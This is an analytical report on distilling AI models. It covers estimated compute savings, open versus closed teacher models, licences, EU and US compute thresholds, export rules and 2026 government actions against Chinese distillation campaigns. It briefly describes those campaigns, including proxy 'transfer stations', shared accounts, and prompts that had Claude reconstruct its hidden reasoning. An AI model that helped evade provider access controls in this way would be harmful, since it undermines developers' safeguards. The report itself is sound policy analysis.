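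Anthropic doesn't say what the fraction is, but it does describe how much the companies wanted the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would help make up for hidden reasoning traces. This is good evidence that the companies expected to benefit, but little evidence of how much their models improved. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the chip controls that it believes the campaigns undermine.

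*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the fullest argument for a large effect. It says that developers can use a strong model not only for its traces but also to write synthetic data, clean existing data and grade attempts during RL. Each use can raise the starting point for the next stage, so the gains compound. The report also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile.

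That argument shows only that the companies expected the benefit to exceed the price of access to Claude, which costs far less than a cluster of chips. CNAS also cites Epoch AI's measurements, so part of its case depends on the comparison between models distilled from R1 and models that don't reason at length.

The volume of data is also weak evidence of how much compute distillation saves. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumes, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 4.3 billion in R1's fine-tuning set. So CNAS can't be right, in DeepSeek's case, that the tokens extracted would exceed that set by orders of magnitude even when divided among the three companies. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 30 to 75 times the set. But a dataset 75 times larger need not have 75 times the effect, because a thousand well-chosen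 traces can teach a strong base model to reason.

CNAS explains why nobody can measure the gain directly. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, but analysts have access to neither the model nor the data. The two runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't show the size of the gain either. Chinese models score closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because science and programming skills are easier to distil or just because Chinese developers put more work into them.

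In November 2026, a US official familiar with talks between American and Chinese regulators said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures. According to the report, distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

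American developers buy expert-written examples from firms such as Scale AI. China has few such firms, and the two sides also interpret this differently. CNAS takes it as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. An essay on the blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, agrees that some independent ones use distillation to make up for missing data. But it argues that laboratories inside large technology companies have other sources, and that a data industry is far easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines, so losing access to teacher models would be a temporary setback. If this is right, much of what distillation saves a developer is the money and time needed to collect expert examples, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

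### What carries over to open teachers

Most of these uses work at least as well with a downloaded teacher, because the recipient can see its full traces and no provider can cut off access. CNAS also notes that once one Chinese developer has acquired skills from an American model, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

A developer that distils from an open-weight model has to supply the chips to run the teacher, rather than using someone else's for free. Generating 150 to 400 billion tokens with an open teacher of R1's size would take about 1.1 to 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 30,000 to 420,000 H800 hours at the 2% to 10% utilisation assumed earlier. By comparison, DeepSeek used 147,000 H800 hours for all of R1's post-training. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips anyway. Having to run the teacher increases that need.

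The claims about closed teachers also depend on those teachers being better than anything the recipient could download.

### Why the effect may be shrinking

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than the public debate suggests. In his Interconnects response to Anthropic's statement, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model, but thought the amounts collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their post-training. He did not consider distillation crucial to the performance of these companies' models. His main reason is that the best models now need large-scale RL on text they generate themselves.

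In August 2026 Lambert responded to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had said that distillation was happening during RL and becoming more important. Lambert argued that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use a model as expensive as Anthropic's Fable as a teacher during RL, and that model graders are messy and wouldn't help much. He thinks distillation has its main effect earlier, in fine-tuning or the last part of pretraining, where the student learns its first reasoning habits from the traces. A long process of filtering, further data generation and RL follows. As developers have expanded RL, the traces have contributed a smaller share of the final performance, and he expects this to continue.

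This weakens Epoch AI's estimate as a guide to current models. DeepSeek did no RL on its students, so their scores came only from R1's traces and the base model. The scores also date from the period when, by Lambert's account, distillation mattered most. Epoch AI itself says that developers short of compute will probably still have to build RL environments and run the training.

Distillation can save just as much compute even when it accounts for a smaller share of the final performance. If a teacher's traces save a developer 50,000 chip-hours at the start of RL, they still do so when the rest of the run is ten times larger. If a better starting point also makes every later hour more productive, the saving grows with the run. To measure the saving, a developer would have to run the same large-scale RL from two starting points, one with a teacher's traces and one without. None of the companies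 discussed here has published such a comparison.

Lambert also makes an exception for new subjects. He thinks a first set of answers from a frontier model would be very useful on CritPt, a test of research-level physics where American laboratories are far ahead. Without them, a model may produce no successful attempts for RL to reward. The benefit fades as the subject becomes familiar. In February, Lambert named Claude's skill at long tasks with tools as worth copying, but he expected the advantage to fade within months.

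### Scoring the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and a downloaded teacher scores them. This took a tenth of the GPU hours that RL did in Alibaba's comparison. If that result held generally, Lambert's argument about RL would be much weaker for open teachers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, tested this at Salesforce by plotting accuracy against training FLOP. For a student with Nₛ parameters, RL takes about 10 × Nₛ operations for each token the student writes: 2 × Nₛ to generate the token, 2 × Nₛ to recompute its probability and 6 × Nₛ to update the weights. Scoring the token with a teacher of Nₜ parameters adds 2 × Nₜ. A teacher five times the student's size therefore doubles the compute per token, so distillation saves compute only if the student reaches the same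 accuracy in fewer than half as many tokens.

In tests with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and ready-made Qwen3 teachers of up to 32 billion, reinforcement learning (RL) was usually more accurate than distillation for the same compute. In programming, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% with RL after 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. With distillation, it peaked at 36.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and at 28.7% with a 32-billion-parameter one, after roughly a hundred times as much compute. Students of ready-made teachers also tended to write longer and longer answers, so each step took more compute.

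Liu and colleagues found that RL beat learning from a teacher even when they selected problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher had solved more than 60% of the time. Those problems should have favoured the teacher, because they give RL very few successes to reward. In mathematics, an outside teacher beat RL when the student wrote one answer per question instead of eight, but it had no advantage in programming or in training on several subjects.

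The method did work very well when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through RL. In mathematics, the student matched this teacher with 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute RL had needed to reach the same accuracy. This fits Lu's result at Thinking Machines with the same kind of teacher. In both cases, however, somebody has to run the RL first.

Alibaba's result is harder to reconcile with these. Its student had already learned from text by larger Qwen3 models, so it probably wrote much as its teachers did. Liu and colleagues found that distillation went better when student and teacher gave high probability to the same tokens. Yet in their tests, distilling from QwQ-32B did not beat RL even when the student had first been fine-tuned on that model's traces. They also measured compute in FLOP. Measured in chip-hours, the teacher would add less compute, but the programming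 students' accuracy would still have peaked well below what RL reached.

A developer can also combine a teacher's scores with ordinary rewards, which Liu and colleagues did not test. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* reports that after the early part of training, such a combination took less time per step than plain RL, even though the teacher was larger than the student, because the student learned the teacher's shorter reasoning. This teacher had also been trained with RL.

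A downloaded teacher can reduce the number of attempts a student model needs, mainly when the two models are closely related, but the student still has to generate the rest.

### The best open teacher as a ceiling

All these savings apply to reaching a level of capability that some teacher already has. A distilled student can sometimes surpass its teacher, although Interconnected claims it never can. Inkling beat Kimi K2.5 on most tests, and Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Opus. But a student that passes its teacher generally does so using its own developer's compute, and distillation saves little of that. Inkling, for example, had its own very large pretraining and RL runs. Epoch AI considers original innovation the only one of its three routes that could take a company past the leaders, although catching up with less compute makes the attempt easier.

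The best open model is the most capable one that a recipient of open weights can get. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far that model trails the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

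Earlier releases were about as far behind when they came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good private models sooner, so the true lag is probably longer.

A student distilled from such a teacher comes out even later. If a developer had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it was released and taken three months to train a student to the same level, the student would have appeared about five months behind the closed frontier. A closed teacher can produce a stronger student, but with a similar delay. Lambert, for example, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3.

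How much compute an open release can save therefore depends on how far behind the recipient is. Anthropic already has a better model, so it could learn at most a few narrow skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind the frontier on the same date, and Amazon could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to make up as many as 84 of those days. A university group that could never have trained either model could gain the most ability, but it wouldn't save the compute for a large training run because it couldn't have done one anyway.

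## How licences, compute thresholds and export rules treat distilled models

Anyone with enough hardware can use a downloaded model as a teacher, but its licence may set conditions for training another model on its outputs. These conditions differ among the main open-weight families.

| Release | Licence | Condition on training other models on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | None |
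| GPT-OSS | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba's own | A distributed student must credit Qwen in its documentation |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | None on outputs, but very large products must display the model's name |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Meta's own | Outputs may improve only Llama models |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | A distributed student's name must begin with "Llama" |

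The MIT licence lets people use the software "without restriction" as long as copies keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek released R1 under this licence and says permitted uses include "distillation for training other LLMs". OpenAI released GPT-OSS under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive, so a developer may use its answers to train a model that competes with OpenAI's. OpenAI's terms for its closed models forbid using those models' answers this way.

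Meta's earlier licences barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. In July 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta replaced the ban with the naming rule and a requirement to display "Built with Llama".

Interconnects reports that closed services have largely not enforced their ban on building competing models. It identifies only one prominent instance of a provider restricting corporate accounts before the recent Chinese cases. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets customers filter for models whose developers allow training on the text those models generate.

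A licence condition on a model's outputs is harder to enforce than one on its weights. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that US copyright protects AI-generated text only if a human contributed enough of the authorship. A licensor would therefore mostly have to rely on its contract with whoever accepted the licence. Someone who trains on a public dataset of Llama's answers may never have accepted Llama's licence. However, the publisher of a dataset can pass conditions on, as Nvidia did with the data used for EngGPT2.

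### How the EU counts a teacher's compute

Several AI laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, because compute is easier to estimate than capability. Distillation makes compute a weaker proxy for capability, since a student model may take little compute to train and still have abilities that came from a much larger training run.

The EU's AI Act has two relevant compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission can make exceptions for unusually narrow models above this threshold and unusually versatile models below it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²³ in July. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic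 risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model reaches the systemic-risk level. The Commission's conditions for such a licence allow little beyond attribution, sharing under comparable terms and narrow safety restrictions. Meta's old ban on using Llama to train other models would therefore probably have disqualified it. Llama would still not qualify, because Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence.

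For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so generating a teacher's traces adds nothing. For the higher one, it counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities more broadly:

- Generating synthetic data counts if the data are private. This includes samples that the developer discarded.
- Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.
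- If the model starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts.
- The compute used to train a distillation teacher does not count.

The guidelines don't specifically address on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student generates. Their general rule is to include all compute that contributes to capabilities, so the compute used for scoring probably counts.

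Casper and colleagues say an earlier Commission draft counted teacher models toward the compute total, and they support doing so. They also want to exclude open resources from that total. A downloaded teacher is both a teacher model and an open resource, so it isn't obvious how their approach would treat one.

### One student under four rules

Suppose a developer pretrains a student with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then downloads a teacher that uses 500 billion parameters per token and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens, which takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer keeps the best 500 billion tokens and trains the student on them once, which takes 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

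| Rule | FLOP counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the teacher's text stays private | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |
| EU, if the teacher's text is public | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose model without that presumption |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Test based on cost | Frontier model |
| New York's amended Act and California's SB 53 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Not a frontier model |

This student's classification under the EU rules depends on whether the traces are public, even though its weights would be the same either way. A developer just above the compute threshold could try to get below it by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so two honest developers could disagree about whether this student exceeds the threshold.

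New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered distilled models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Training the student would take about 6.6 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $13 million at $2 an hour. The student would therefore have counted as a frontier model if its teacher's training compute had cost more than $100 million.

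But the original Act imposed its duties only on large developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A developer whose only frontier model was this student would have had no duties under it. The clause also applied only if the teacher was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Inkling, by the earlier estimate, used about a ninth of that in pretraining, and R1 used far less. The clause was therefore more likely to apply to large companies that distil the biggest models than to most recipients of open weights.

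Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Both laws now set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and impose their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

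The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. It doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. Even if the compute used to generate the synthetic data were included, the student in the example would have used only about a ninth of the limit.

### Distilling into an existing model

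Many developers distil into a base model they have downloaded, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5. The EU then has to decide whether the developer has become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* says that developers will meet this test only in exceptional circumstances.

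By the earlier calculation, fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took less than 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain its base, well below the one-third threshold. Yet the student's AIME score was far above that of Alibaba's own version. The Commission uses the threshold to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but it does this poorly when a teacher supplies the data.

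Adding the teacher's full training compute would overcount the compute behind some students. The hypothetical student would count as a model of more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but so would a small translation model trained on a few thousand of the same teacher's answers. Replacement compute would be a better measure, but regulators cannot observe it.

The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This avoids the problem of dividing up compute, but the Commission first needs evidence about the student. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and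 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Export rules and published weights

US export regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has published. The January 2025 "diffusion rule" therefore left open weights unrestricted. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open model, since controlling them would have achieved little.

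The rule's limit of 10²⁶ operations applied to a model's own training, so a closed-weight student model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have fallen below it even if its teacher had exceeded it. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. No general compute threshold for exporting weights has replaced it.

Export controls on closed weights can limit what ARI's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* calls white-box distillation, which requires the teacher's parameters. These controls do not stop a foreign developer from buying the teacher's text output through an API. ARI suggests that lawmakers consider bills such as the ENFORCE Act and the Remote Access Security Act as controls expand from chips to models.

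The Commerce Department can also restrict a particular closed model, as it did with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, but such an order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### The 2026 measures against distillation

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models and promised to help companies defend themselves, according to CNAS. The White House also warned that distillation could strip out safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memorandum came two months after Anthropic published its figures on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

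In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a longer accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

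The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The summary of their advisory says that it significantly shortens development and reduces its expense, but doesn't quantify either effect. As with Anthropic's figures, the number of tokens alone is weak evidence of the benefit.

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. It would direct the government to identify, punish and deter "model extraction attacks", and would provide for sanctions. Sokhansanj still described it as a proposal in July.

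These measures target access to closed services. CNAS limits its term "adversarial distillation" to unauthorised access to American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary, and the agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique. The defences CNAS discusses rely on what a user asks, who the user is, where the requests come from and how the user behaves over time. Even for closed models, these signals are fragmented because a distiller can spread its requests across the developer's own API and several cloud providers. Some of those providers promise customers not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer.

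A developer that runs a downloaded teacher on its own chips sends no requests to the teacher's developer, needs no false account, and breaches no terms if the licence permits distillation. The measures could therefore push some distillers from closed teachers to open ones. The setback for them would depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which was about three months in Raschka's December comparison.

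### Whether distillation is theft

The House bill's name implies that distillation can be theft. Sokhansanj argues that this is mostly wrong under US law. Distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and the AI companies haven't claimed that it infringes their patents. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but any customer can obtain a model's ordinary answers.

Sokhansanj thinks the case would be stronger if distillers obtained hidden reasoning traces or token probabilities, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. The September advisory lists extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics, which may weaken that claim. But a model prompted to reconstruct its reasoning does not necessarily reveal the original trace, and the difference could matter in court.

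The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, offers a more plausible route. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act, but using false accounts to regain access after a provider has cut it off might be. Sokhansanj therefore recommends acting against fraud and letting AI companies share information about it without risking antitrust trouble. None of this would apply to someone who lawfully downloaded the teacher model.

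### Who wants limits, and who would bear them

CNAS argues that policymakers should not wait for exact measurements. It says that Chinese developers keep the gains they make from each new generation of American models, and that China's military and security services already use models from DeepSeek and others. It also worries that AI will soon speed up AI research, which would make any capability extracted now more valuable later. Just Security likewise treats covert distillation as part of a strategic contest, in which America's compute advantage helps sustain its lead of about seven months.

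If these concerns are right, they are also an argument for limiting releases. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model with a dangerous skill, everyone else can legally distil that skill, whether the developer acquired it through fraud or built it honestly. Restrictions on accounts come too late to prevent this, so a government that wanted to do so would have to act before publication. CNAS's definition does not go that far, and it lists Ai2's use of distillation for Olmo 3 as a legitimate example.

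In *The distillation panic*, Lambert worries that rules against covert access will grow into rules against open models. He fears vague liability or paperwork that large companies could handle and small contributors could not, though he does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. He notes that congressional oversight has already turned to American companies that build on Chinese models. If nearly all Chinese open-weight models became unusable in the United States, he thinks Western academics and smaller companies would lose the most. Building replacements that people adopt would take more than six months, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other fields.

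He also doubts that penalties would stop the Chinese companies. He would call their conduct jailbreaking or API abuse rather than distillation, to avoid tainting a standard technique. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who accused China of the campaigns, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

The evidence on compute favours narrow rules for now. Nobody has measured how much the covert campaigns helped, and a broad restriction would also affect Nvidia's Nemotron and Ai2's Olmo, whose developers disclosed their use of other companies' models. Sokhansanj proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help. If open-weight models do, blocking access to closed teachers would prevent little of the harm.

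### Can a published model refuse to teach?

No known technical measure can reliably stop people from using a published model as a teacher. A closed service's defences, such as hiding the model's reasoning or altering its answers to make them less useful for training, depend on controlling the software that runs the model. The recipient of a published model controls that software.

A developer could make its model a worse teacher by training it to write terse reasoning. In the OpenThoughts experiments, cutting self-correction from the traces roughly halved a student's score. But a recipient could fine-tune the teacher to write out its reasoning again, or use the teacher's probabilities to score the student's own text. Terse reasoning might also make the model worse for ordinary users.

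Watermarks, statistical patterns in a model's word choices, could help reveal that a student learned from a particular teacher. They would not prevent the training, and anyone who runs the model can usually switch off a watermark that the sampling software adds. The developer can keep a skill out of the weights altogether, but then people who only want to run the model don't get it either.
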